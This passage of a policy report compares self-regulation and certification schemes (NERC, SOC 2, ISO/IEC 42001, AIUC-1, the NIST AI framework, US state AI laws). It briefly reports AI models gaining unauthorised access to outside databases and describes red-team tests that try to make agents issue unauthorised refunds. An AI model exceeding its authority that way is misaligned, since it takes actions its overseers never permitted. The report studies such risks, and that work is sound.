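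Most companies followed most of the rules, but NERC could not fine those that didn't. A company that cut back its tree-trimming or put off buying new control-room software kept all the savings, while its neighbours shared the cost of any blackout. This problem got worse in the 1990s, when regulators opened the wholesale electricity market to competition. Companies that had been friendly local monopolies now had rivals, and extra spending on reliability could put them at a disadvantage. Some of the rules were also too vague for anyone to say for sure that a company had broken them.

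Two large blackouts in the western states in 1996, which both began when power lines touched trees, led expert panels to recommend compulsory standards. NERC itself asked Congress for legal backing. Congress considered several bills, but they stalled in wider disputes over energy policy.

On 14 August 2003 the alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio, and the operators didn't realise it. Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three of the company's main lines sagged into trees and shut off, although none was carrying more than its rated load. The operators did not understand what was happening and took no effective action. Just after 4 p.m. another major line failed, and within about eight minutes some 50 million people in eight states and Ontario had lost power.

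A joint US and Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy and the regional organisation overseeing its part of the grid had violated several of NERC's voluntary rules. FirstEnergy had not returned its system to a safe condition within the required 30 minutes of losing the first line, and had not warned its neighbours. The first of the task force's 46 recommendations was to make the standards compulsory, with penalties.

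### Industry drafts, government enforces

Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which required the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the national energy regulator, to choose a single organisation to write and enforce reliability standards. FERC chose NERC in 2006, and the first 83 compulsory standards took effect in June 2007.

Industry experts still draft the standards. NERC publishes each draft for comment and puts it to a vote of groups that include grid owners, generators, customers and regulators. If it passes, NERC's board sends it to FERC, which can approve it or send it back. FERC can also order NERC to produce a standard on a particular problem, but can't write one itself. People who run power systems therefore keep control of the technical decisions, but they can't ignore a problem that FERC wants addressed.

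NERC and its regional organisations audit companies and propose penalties, which FERC can review. FERC can also investigate and punish violations itself. The Act allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to a $25 million settlement over a 2008 blackout.

The rules cover the high-voltage network rather than local distribution, and they exempt most very small generators. Other companies' duties depend on their role in the grid. This tiering by risk works because a generator's size is a fairly good guide to how much damage its failure could do.

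The lack of another blackout on the scale of 2003 is weak evidence that compulsory standards work, because the region also went 38 years between the blackouts of 1965 and 2003 under voluntary rules or none. The industry's response to cold weather is better evidence. After a freeze shut down power plants in Texas and the Southwest in February 2011, FERC and NERC recommended that owners protect their equipment, and NERC issued voluntary guidance. In February 2021 a more severe freeze again disabled many plants, and more than 4 million Texas homes and businesses lost power. Compulsory standards for cold weather followed in 2023. The industry had ignored much of the advice for ten years, even though FERC and NERC could have made it binding at any time.

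### What explains the three results

| | Responsible Care | INPO | NERC before 2007 | NERC since 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 | All 26 operators in 2010 | Most large power companies | Over 1,000, by law |
| Who checks | The firm; outside auditors from 2005 | INPO staff and peers from other plants | Mainly regional industry councils | Regional organisations, NERC and FERC |
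| Sanctions | Expulsion, not used in the first decade | Peer pressure, higher premiums, a report to the NRC | No fines | Fines |
| Regulator in reserve | None with a role in the programme | NRC, which can close a plant | None able to enforce the rules | FERC |

Peer pressure is easier in a small group. Twenty-six nuclear chief executives can meet in one room and know who is putting the rest at risk, which 1,500 chemical firms can't do. But large groups can also be held to common standards, as NERC's electricity standards now bind over a thousand companies.

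Inspection helps if the inspectors know the work and examine performance. INPO's teams watched operators do their jobs, while Responsible Care's auditors checked management systems. The chemical studies suggest that outside audits don't help much if a plant can't fail them for poor results.

Sanctions and a regulator ready to step in probably mattered most. Peach Bottom's managers resisted INPO until the NRC closed the plant, and power companies could ignore NERC's rules until Congress authorised fines. King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, similarly lists outside pressure, impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules as features of effective programmes. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) also expect better compliance with government-enforced AI security standards than with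 industry-led certification, which is a concern for the self-regulatory body that AI companies are planning.

The body that writes the rules may also need to avoid lobbying. The National Commission found that the American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for offshore drilling while campaigning against stricter regulation. One industry representative told investigators that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". The chemical association had the same two roles, whereas INPO's main job was safety.

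We can't tell from three industries how much each of these differences contributed. INPO had few members, expert inspectors, a supportive insurer and a powerful regulator, so its record would look the same even if only two of these mattered. The outcomes are also hard to compare across industries, because researchers can measure pollution every year but must wait decades for enough blackouts or reactor accidents to analyze. Changes within a single industry are more informative. Responsible Care added outside certification while much else stayed the same, and the studies found no improvement. NERC's move to compulsory rules is harder to interpret, because technology and the electricity market were changing too.

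## ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001: certificates that customers ask for

A company that buys online software often gives the supplier its customer records or payroll data but can't easily inspect the supplier's security. Many buyers therefore ask for an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report before they sign. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard on managing information security. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on the supplier's controls. KPMG's *Beyond compliance high quality SOC audits* notes that some customers use SOC reports to decide whether to start or continue doing business with a supplier. A young software company may thus need one to win its first large contract. Two newer schemes, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, take a similar approach to AI.

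### What a buyer learns from each

ISO/IEC 27001 is a management-system standard. A firm decides which parts of its business to cover, assesses the risks to its information, and chooses controls to reduce them. The 2022 edition lists 93 possible controls in an annex, and the firm must state which ones it uses and justify leaving out the rest. It must also audit itself and have senior managers review the results.

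An outside certifier reads the firm's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to check whether the firm follows them. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit at least once a year. It shows that the firm manages security systematically, but the firm decides how much risk is acceptable. The buyer also has to check the scope, because a firm could certify its head office and leave out the team that runs the product.

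The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) governs SOC 2. As Umesh (2026) explains in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, licensed accountants assess a firm's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory. Each criterion comes with suggestions called points of focus, but a firm doesn't need a control for every one, according to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*. A supplier that checks every month who has access to customer data and one that checks once a year could both get a clean opinion, provided they kept to their own schedules and the auditor thought the criterion was broadly met.

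A SOC 2 Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and any failures. A buyer can therefore learn more from a Type II report than from an ISO certificate. The AICPA insists that a SOC 2 report is not a certification, and *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, in the Journal of Accountancy, repeats the point. Many buyers still treat the report as a certification and never read past the auditor's opinion.

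Both kinds of audit rely on samples. If 5 per cent of a firm's access approvals are missing, an auditor who checks 25 at random has about a 28 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong.

### The cost to a small firm

A first SOC 2 report normally takes six to twelve months, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*. ISO/IEC 27001 certification takes a small firm about as long. Price guides, mostly from companies that sell compliance software, commonly put the auditor's fee for either at roughly $10,000 to $50,000.

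Much of this cost is fixed. Under the 2015 rules for ISO/IEC 27001 certifiers, the starting point for a first audit is 5 auditor days for a firm with up to 10 people and 18.5 days for one with about 1,000. That works out to half a day per person at a 10-person firm and about nine minutes per person at the larger one.

The firm's own time can cost more than the audit. Suppose a firm with revenue of $500,000 pays an auditor $25,000, and an engineer who costs $150,000 a year spends three months preparing. The engineer's time costs $37,500, which brings the total to $62,500, or 12.5 per cent of revenue. Software can collect some of the evidence automatically, but *Understanding SOC Automation* (2026), by the accounting firm AAFCPAs, warns that staff must still spend substantial time adapting the controls and checking that the evidence is relevant. Baker Tilly mentions one concession to small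 firms, which may meet the requirements on board oversight with a simpler structure.

### Do certified firms perform better?

The best evidence on management-system certification comes from two older standards, ISO 9001 on quality and ISO 14001 on environmental management. As with Cyber Essentials, better firms may simply be more likely to get certified.

Heras, Dick and Casadesús (2002), in *ISO 9000 registration's impact on sales and profitability*, followed 400 certified and 400 uncertified Spanish companies over five years. The certified companies were more profitable, but they already had been before certification, and the researchers found no evidence of improvement afterwards.

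*The effect of certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (Terlaak and King, 2006) used 11 years of data on American factories and found that they grew faster after certification. Improvements in their operations did not explain the growth, and the effect was larger where buyers found it harder to learn about suppliers. This suggests that the certificate helped factories win customers whether or not it improved their operations.

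In a sample of nearly 1,000 California companies, Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, matched firms that adopted ISO 9001 with similar firms that had not. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Matching can't remove differences that the data don't record, such as a more capable manager who would have improved the firm without the standard.

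The results for ISO 14001 are more encouraging. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, studied over 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution. They found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than others, even after allowing for past emissions, past compliance and the decision to certify. The studies of Responsible Care found no such effect from outside certification. This may be because every Responsible Care member had to certify, including those with no interest in changing, whereas companies chose to certify to ISO 14001.

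These studies measured sales, injuries and pollution, which are easier to count than security breaches. The evidence for ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 is therefore weaker than the already mixed evidence for older, related standards.

### When the audited firm picks the auditor

A firm that wants either document chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested how much this matters in a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). The law there required many plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59 per cent actually did.

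For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Auditors in this group were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than a judgement about whether a security control is adequate. Even so, this is much stronger evidence than the usual complaint about conflicts of interest, because plants were assigned at random and their actual pollution fell.

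ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 both have some safeguards for auditors' independence. For ISO/IEC 27001, national accreditation bodies supervise certifiers, and certifiers may not consult on management systems they certify. SOC 2 auditors must follow the AICPA's independence rules. But competition has moved towards speed and price. *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, published in the Journal of Accountancy in February 2026, describes accountants' warnings that software vendors' promises of faster, cheaper reports were putting the credibility of SOC work at risk.

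### The Delve allegations

The following month, an anonymous group accused Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for security audits, of fabricating evidence. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) also alleged that the start-up wrote auditors' conclusions for audit firms that approved them without proper checks. The allegations concerned both SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, according to *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (IANS, 2026).

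According to Cyber Matters' *The Delve Reckoning*, 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were allegedly almost identical, down to the grammatical errors, and all 259 Type II reports stated that the client had had no security incidents. Delve disputed the claims and attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, as Sherry reports in *The Delve Scandal*. According to WeMoral, the start-up investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve and a class action followed. Neither proves that the allegations are true.

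The absence of incidents is weaker evidence than Cyber Matters suggests by treating it as close to a miracle. A SOC 2 report has to disclose only fairly serious incidents, and many of the clients may have been small. If each client had a 1 per cent chance of such an incident, all 259 would avoid one about 7 per cent of the time. If each had a 5 per cent chance, the probability that all would avoid one would be less than one in 500,000. Templates could also explain much of the repeated text, but they could not explain the claim that auditors' conclusions were already in place before clients had described their own companies. If that claim is true, the reports were worthless as independent evidence.

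### How the accountants responded

The AICPA relies on peer review, in which one accounting firm examines another's work. In May 2026 it told reviewers to look for SOC 2 engagements with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that such engagements are "nonconforming", which means they break professional standards. Reviewers who see warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, may now compare several reports, often about five. This change is sensible because a copied report can look fine on its own. From June, AICPA staff also planned to contact the leaders of reviews at firms that do SOC 2 work.

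However, peer review takes place only every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). A firm that issues 200 SOC 2 reports a year could produce 600 between reviews, and a reviewer might read five of them. The usual remedies for problems found in a review are changes to the firm's quality controls or outside checks of completed work. Buyers may not learn the results, because audit firms can choose to keep them private, according to *AICPA peer review* by Secureframe, a compliance software company.

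The AICPA has also warned auditors about their contracts with software vendors. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* advises them to be wary of terms that give the vendor control over evidence or professional judgement, or make the auditor financially dependent on the vendor.

In October 2026 the AICPA proposed new SOC 2 criteria for engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027. Umesh reports that the criteria would add points of focus on AI, including model monitoring, data poisoning and prompt manipulation, which means wording an input to make a model misbehave. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026) covers a separate November proposal on how firms describe their systems.

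### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It applies the approach of ISO/IEC 27001 to AI, and both firms that develop AI and firms that only use it can be certified. The standard requires a firm to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, and consider how its systems could affect individuals and society. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as training data quality, testing, records and information for users. As with ISO/IEC 27001, a firm may leave out controls if it can justify doing so.

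An auditor asks to see the risk assessments, checks that the right people approved them, and reviews how the firm applied its procedures to a sample of AI systems. Certification may help a firm's legal position in some American states, but ISO/IEC 42001 was not written to support the European Union's AI Act.

ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025, sets extra rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers. Its contents list includes conflicts of interest, auditors' technical knowledge, the length of audits, and when to suspend or withdraw a certificate. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) links the competence rules to the market being new. Certification had already begun by then. According to Sensiba, an audit firm, the American accreditation body ANAB approved its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier in September 2024.

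Large AI companies were among the first to certify. Amazon's cloud division announced a certificate for several of its AI services in November 2024, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025. Much smaller companies also hold one, including Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors. The same standard can therefore cover both a frontier developer and a firm that builds on other companies' models, though partly because it leaves so many decisions to each company.

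Suppose a developer decides to accept a model that gives real help with up to 5 per cent of requests to plan a cyberattack. It tests the model, finds a rate of 4 per cent, records the result and gets a manager's approval. An auditor could find every record in order and have no reason to refuse a certificate. The standard sets no maximum for this rate, and the auditor does not repeat the test. The developer may also release several new models before the next annual audit.

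### AIUC-1: tests, certificates and insurance

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (systems that take actions with little human supervision), does include outside tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched it in July 2025. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) describes a combination of standard, audit and insurance in which safer agents could get better terms. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, compared AIUC-1 to SOC 2.

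The July 2026 version has 51 requirements. AIUC supplied them with its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to an international body of financial regulators. Outside experts must test an agent at least every three months for harmful answers, invented facts and unauthorised use of tools such as payment systems. In one of AIUC's examples, a tester tries to make an agent issue an unauthorised refund.

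| | SOC 2 Type II | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Controls that the firm describes | How the firm manages AI | A particular AI agent |
| Who tests the AI's behaviour | Nobody, unless a control requires it | The firm | AIUC, at least quarterly |
| Who oversees the auditors | State licensing boards and AICPA peer review | National accreditation bodies | AIUC |
| Who chooses the auditor | The audited firm | The audited firm | The audited firm |

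AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser compares this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. Zeltser also points out that AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so a vendor can decide which of its products to submit and which tools and data to include.

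AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused harm. There is some precedent, since fire insurers helped create Underwriters Laboratories and the nuclear industry's insurer charged safer plants less. The argument depends on AIUC bearing a good part of the losses itself, and Goldman reported that it was working with other insurers, which it did not name. The argument is also weaker for very large losses. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) relays the company's premise that a $20 coding agent could cause $200 million of damage, but an insurer whose policy paid at most $10 million would lose no more from that than from $10 million of damage.

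Most of the evidence on how well AIUC-1 works comes from AIUC and its customers. KPMG (2026) announced that one of its AI products had been through more than 900 tests. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the start-up ElevenLabs' voice agents, which are covered by the first AIUC-1 insurance policy, went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks to be certified. The number of tests is of little use without the results. Even if an agent passed all of 900 randomly chosen tests, its true failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 300, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, an agent that handled a million requests a month would fail more than 3,000 times a month. A better measure would be whether certified agents cause fewer losses than similar uncertified ones.

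AIUC concedes some of these limits in its submission. It discloses its commercial interest in outside audits and warns that relying on a few assurance providers could create "correlated false confidence". The standard is also weakest on the most serious risks. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, a firm must "implement or document" guardrails, presumably so that a small firm can rely on its model supplier's guardrails. The underlying model's safety then depends on a developer that may not hold the certificate.

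In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The certification is in a pilot phase, and Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027. The AICPA's involvement could bring more outside scrutiny of the auditors, but its peer reviewers are still working out how to catch copied SOC 2 reports.

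## The NIST AI framework in American state law and courts

A certificate matters only to a firm whose customers ask for one. Legislatures and courts can influence other firms, either by protecting those that follow a voluntary standard from some lawsuits or by treating the standard as evidence of what a careful firm does. When American state laws name a standard for AI, it is usually the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the federal standards agency. The framework is free, and NIST doesn't certify anyone against it.

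### Seventy-two outcomes and no pass mark

NIST released its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* on 26 January 2023, after three workshops and two public drafts. NIST describes the framework as voluntary and suitable for organisations of all sizes.

The framework has four functions. "Govern" covers the organisation's policies, responsibilities, training and suppliers. "Map" covers what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm. "Measure" covers testing and monitoring, and "manage" covers what the organisation does about the risks it finds, including whether to release the system. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides these functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome, for example that the organisation has documented the limits of a system's knowledge, or can deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

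NIST doesn't intend the list as a checklist, and accepts that some organisations will apply only part of it. It also sets no limit on risk, because the acceptable level depends heavily on the context and the use. According to NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), an organisation should follow any limits already set by law or its industry, and otherwise "define reasonable risk tolerance" itself. One subcategory requires the remaining risk to stay within that tolerance, but an organisation can meet this requirement by setting a high tolerance. NIST does advise stopping work on a system whose risks are unacceptable, such as catastrophic ones, but gives no test for when a risk becomes unacceptable. It also notes that experts had not agreed on how to measure AI risks, and that crude measures can be gamed.

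A companion document, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It lists 12 risks and suggests actions for each. The risks include help with chemical and biological weapons, false statements, privacy leaks, harmful bias and hacking. NIST included only risks for which it had evidence in July 2024, and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. Some of these are no longer speculative. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, describes models that have gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The profile covers people who use AI to hack, but none of its 12 definitions describes a model that exceeds its authority.

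NIST is now revising the main framework. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page announces an April 2026 concept note for a new profile on critical infrastructure. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes another project to adapt NIST's catalogue of security controls to AI, which could give companies more specific requirements than the framework.

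On 29 September 2026, an executive order directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. On 30 September, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) web page still listed the framework under its old name.

### What five people would have to write

Imagine a five-person company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants, built on another developer's language model. To make a credible claim that it follows the framework, it would need something like this:

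| Function | What the company would produce |
|---|---|
| Govern | A short policy naming who approves releases; a list of the hiring laws that apply; an inventory of its AI systems; a plan in case the supplier's model fails |
| Map | A description of the tool's intended use and known limits; the harms it could cause, with the likelihood and severity of each; the level of risk the company accepts |
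| Measure | Test data and results for accuracy, security, privacy and differences between groups of applicants; a list of risks it can't measure |
| Manage | A recorded decision to release; a ranked list of risks and responses; a notice to customers about remaining risks; a way to switch the tool off; an incident log |

One employee could probably write most of this in a few weeks, though the testing might take longer. Independent assessment is harder, because NIST wants regular assessments to involve outside assessors or internal experts who didn't build the system, and a company of five may have no such experts. NIST recognises that small organisations may face different challenges, but offers them flexibility instead of a separate, shorter version of the framework.

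If the tests show that the tool wrongly rejects 12 per cent of qualified women and 8 per cent of qualified men, the company has to evaluate and document that gap. The framework doesn't settle whether a four-percentage-point gap is acceptable, so one company could release the tool and another withhold it, and both could claim to follow NIST.

### Ohio and Texas reward security programmes

State legislatures had already tried to encourage good practice through safe harbours in data security, where the standards are more specific. Ohio's Data Protection Act took effect on 2 November 2018. It gives firms an incentive rather than creating a minimum security standard, according to the law blog Password Protected (2018).

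The incentive is an affirmative defence, which can defeat a lawsuit if the defendant proves it. If hackers steal a firm's customer records and the customers sue over its poor security, the firm can win by showing that it had a written security programme, followed it, and "reasonably" conformed to a recognised framework. The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* lists several, including NIST's cybersecurity framework, the ISO/IEC 27000 series and the controls of the non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS). The payment card standard counts only if the firm also follows another framework on the list. The defence covers tort claims, such as negligence, but not claims for breach of contract.

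Ohio doesn't require certification, so a firm may believe for years that it qualifies and learn otherwise when a court first examines its programme after a breach.

Businesses of every size can use the defence. The scale of a firm's programme must suit the firm's size, complexity, activities and resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools. These factors are sensible, but they don't specify what the owner of a small shop should do.

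Texas chose fixed tiers. Its law, SB 2610, took effect on 1 September 2025 and covers businesses with fewer than 250 employees that hold sensitive personal information. The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Cybersecurity Program* (2025) sets these requirements:

| Employees | Required programme |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | Simplified requirements, including password policies and appropriate staff training |
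| 20 to 99 | Moderate requirements, including CIS Controls Implementation Group 1, a set of basic safeguards |
| 100 to 249 | Conformity with a recognised framework |
| 250 or more | Not eligible |

Owners can quickly find their tier, but headcount is a poor measure of risk. A 15-person company with a million medical records falls into the lightest tier, while a restaurant group with 150 staff has to follow a full framework. The medical company would face stricter requirements under Ohio's factors.

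The Texas wording is also unclear for small firms. A separate clause requires every programme, whatever the firm's size, to conform to a recognised framework, which, read literally, would make the lighter tiers pointless. A court will probably decide that the legislature meant the tiers to reduce the requirement for smaller firms, but a ten-person firm can't be certain of that.

Texas law gives qualifying firms less protection than Ohio law. They avoid only exemplary damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, and still have to compensate people for their losses. Texas courts award exemplary damages only for fraud, malice or gross negligence. A firm that trains its staff and maintains a real security programme would rarely be guilty of those anyway.

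### AI laws use the same framework in different ways

The Texas AI act, a separate law that took effect in January 2026, also has a defence. Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature* says a defendant can escape liability if it substantially complied with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. That reading may be too generous. The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* mentions frameworks in a list of ways a defendant might discover its own violation, and ties them to an internal review. A court could decide that the defence protects only firms that both follow a framework and find the problem themselves.

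The defence may also rarely be needed. The act mainly forbids deliberate misuse, such as building a system to encourage self-harm, and only the attorney general can enforce it. A company that sincerely tried to follow NIST's advice would rarely break such a rule.

Colorado went further in 2024. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, describes it as the first state to require firms that use high-risk AI to run a risk management programme aligned with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a recognised equivalent. Colorado also offered developers and users of AI a defence against its attorney general if they complied with such a framework.

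None of this took effect. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), a presidential order criticised the Colorado act as excessive in December 2025, a large AI developer sued over it in April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case on the developer's side. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May, weeks before the original act was due to start on 30 June (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

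Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that Colorado's new law drops the duties to maintain a risk management framework and carry out impact assessments. It also drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The remaining provisions mostly cover transparency, documentation and consumer rights where automated tools materially influence important decisions, such as those about jobs or education. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the law will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

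Montana's rule is narrower. According to Fryc's summary, it requires a firm that deploys AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk management framework that "considers" outside standards. A power company could presumably reject much of NIST's advice and still comply, as long as it could show that it had considered the advice.

### Disclosure by frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't name NIST or ISO or specify which standards to adopt, so a developer could answer that it uses very few. But the developer must follow whatever framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't.

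SB 53 has two thresholds. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold still have some duties, such as reporting serious incidents, but don't have to publish a safety framework. The five-person company with the hiring tool has no duties under the law because it trained no frontier model.

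New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to describe how they "handle" outside standards. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports the same revenue threshold of $500 million. Developers in New York have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation.

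Illinois's law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes this as the first such requirement in any state. If auditors compare a developer only with its own published framework, a company that promised little could pass more easily than one that promised a lot.

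| Law | Role of outside standards | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Texas AI act | Part of a defence | Developers and users of AI, of any size |
| Colorado, 2024 version | A duty and a defence | Firms using high-risk AI; developers for the defence |
| Colorado, 2026 version | No duty to maintain a risk framework | Firms using automated tools for important decisions |
| Montana | Firms must consider them | Firms using AI in critical infrastructure |
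| California and New York | Developers must disclose how they use them | Large frontier developers |

Ziosi calls California's approach "trust but verify". The state lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose enough for officials to learn which practices work. This is a reasonable way to collect evidence for a later standard, but it doesn't yet create a common baseline, because two large developers can comply with very different frameworks.

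Revenue is also an imperfect measure of danger. A new laboratory with plenty of investment and no product could train a model as capable as its rivals' while earning well below $500 million.

### Standards as evidence in court

Even if no statute mentions a voluntary standard, either side in a negligence case can use it as evidence of reasonable care.

Fryc cites a South Carolina case from 2000, *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five*, about a child who broke her leg on climbing bars at school. The appeal court ruled that the trial judge was wrong to keep national playground safety guidelines from the jury, observing that industry standards are "often highly probative when defining a standard of care". In a 2012 case against the cruise line Royal Caribbean, a federal court in Florida held that advisory guidelines were admissible but "not conclusive". A claimant could therefore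 use the NIST framework to argue that a developer should have tested its product, and the developer could use it to argue that its testing was adequate.

Standards can also matter in strict liability, where the claimant need only prove, for example, that a product was defective, not that the defendant was careless. Most American courts let the jury hear that a product met industry standards, but Pennsylvania's are among the exceptions. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2021), a scaffold platform gave way beneath a carpenter, and the manufacturer could not tell the jury that the scaffold complied with safety standards.

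The third area is punitive damages, where following industry standards often helps a defendant show good faith. Fryc lists cases in which it wasn't enough. One manufacturer had resisted safer designs to save money, and another had knowingly endangered people. In *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), a baby died when the front seat of a minivan collapsed backwards in a crash. The company had followed industry standards, but it knew about the remaining risk and neither fixed the problem nor warned its customers.

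*Flax* implies that an AI developer that records its risks without warning its customers could be worse off in court than one that never recorded them. The NIST framework asks a company to write down the risks that remain after it has done what it can. If one of those risks later injures someone, the document proves that the company knew about it. The company would be in a better position if it had also followed NIST's advice to document such risks for its customers, since DaimlerChrysler, among other failures, gave no warning.

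Fryc goes further and writes that courts already use frameworks like NIST's to define reasonable care for AI. The rulings Fryc cites on the use of standards concern playgrounds, ships, vehicles, tyres and scaffolding, so they don't directly support this claim. They make it likely that courts will admit the NIST framework as evidence, but it is harder to predict how much weight judges and juries will give it.

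Much of the difficulty is that the framework sets no pass mark. If an electrician uses wire that is too thin for the circuit, an expert can point to the rule and measure the wire. In a case about the hiring tool, the claimant's expert might testify that a reasonable developer would not have released a tool with a gap of four percentage points. The company's expert could reply that NIST leaves the limit to the company, which set it at five. Both would be describing the framework correctly, and the jury would have to choose a limit itself.

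The same problem affects the statutory defences. "Substantially complies" has a fairly clear meaning for a list of security controls, since a court can count how many the firm had in place. The meaning is much less clear for the NIST framework, which lists 72 outcomes and lets users choose among them. A lenient judge might accept a neat set of documents, while a strict one might ask for evidence on nearly every outcome. A small company can't know which it will face, so it can't be sure its work will qualify it for the defence.

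### Is the protection worth having?

The main attraction of a safe harbour is that it can reach firms that contracts don't. Contracts depend on a gatekeeper, and many small firms don't have one that cares about security or AI safety. But any firm can be sued, so any firm has some reason to want a defence. The state also doesn't have to pay inspectors. The Texas Legislature's analysis of SB 2610 argued that protection from punitive lawsuits would encourage small businesses to invest in security. NFIB, a small-business lobby group, agreed in *Small Business Owners Thank Texas Legislature for Sending Cybersecurity Bill* (2025).

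For a small firm, though, the incentive may be weak. Suppose it has a 2 per cent chance each year of a breach lawsuit that would cost it $200,000, and an Ohio-style defence would defeat half of such lawsuits. The defence is then worth about $2,000 a year. If a proper security programme costs $10,000 a year, a firm that sees no other benefit in the programme won't adopt it for the defence, but a firm that already valued the programme at $9,000 might. The Texas version would be worth less, because it removes only a kind of damages that courts seldom award. A firm that relies on either defence still has to pay lawyers to prove that it qualifies.

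The main objection is that a legal defence based on checking management systems could protect a firm that has good records and a bad product. Auditors of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, made similar checks, and researchers found no effect on emissions or accidents. Ohio reduces this danger by requiring firms to comply with their programmes as well as write them. Even so, when the defence succeeds, people whose data leaked may have to bear losses that the firm would otherwise have paid. Texas avoids most of that unfairness but gives firms a smaller incentive.

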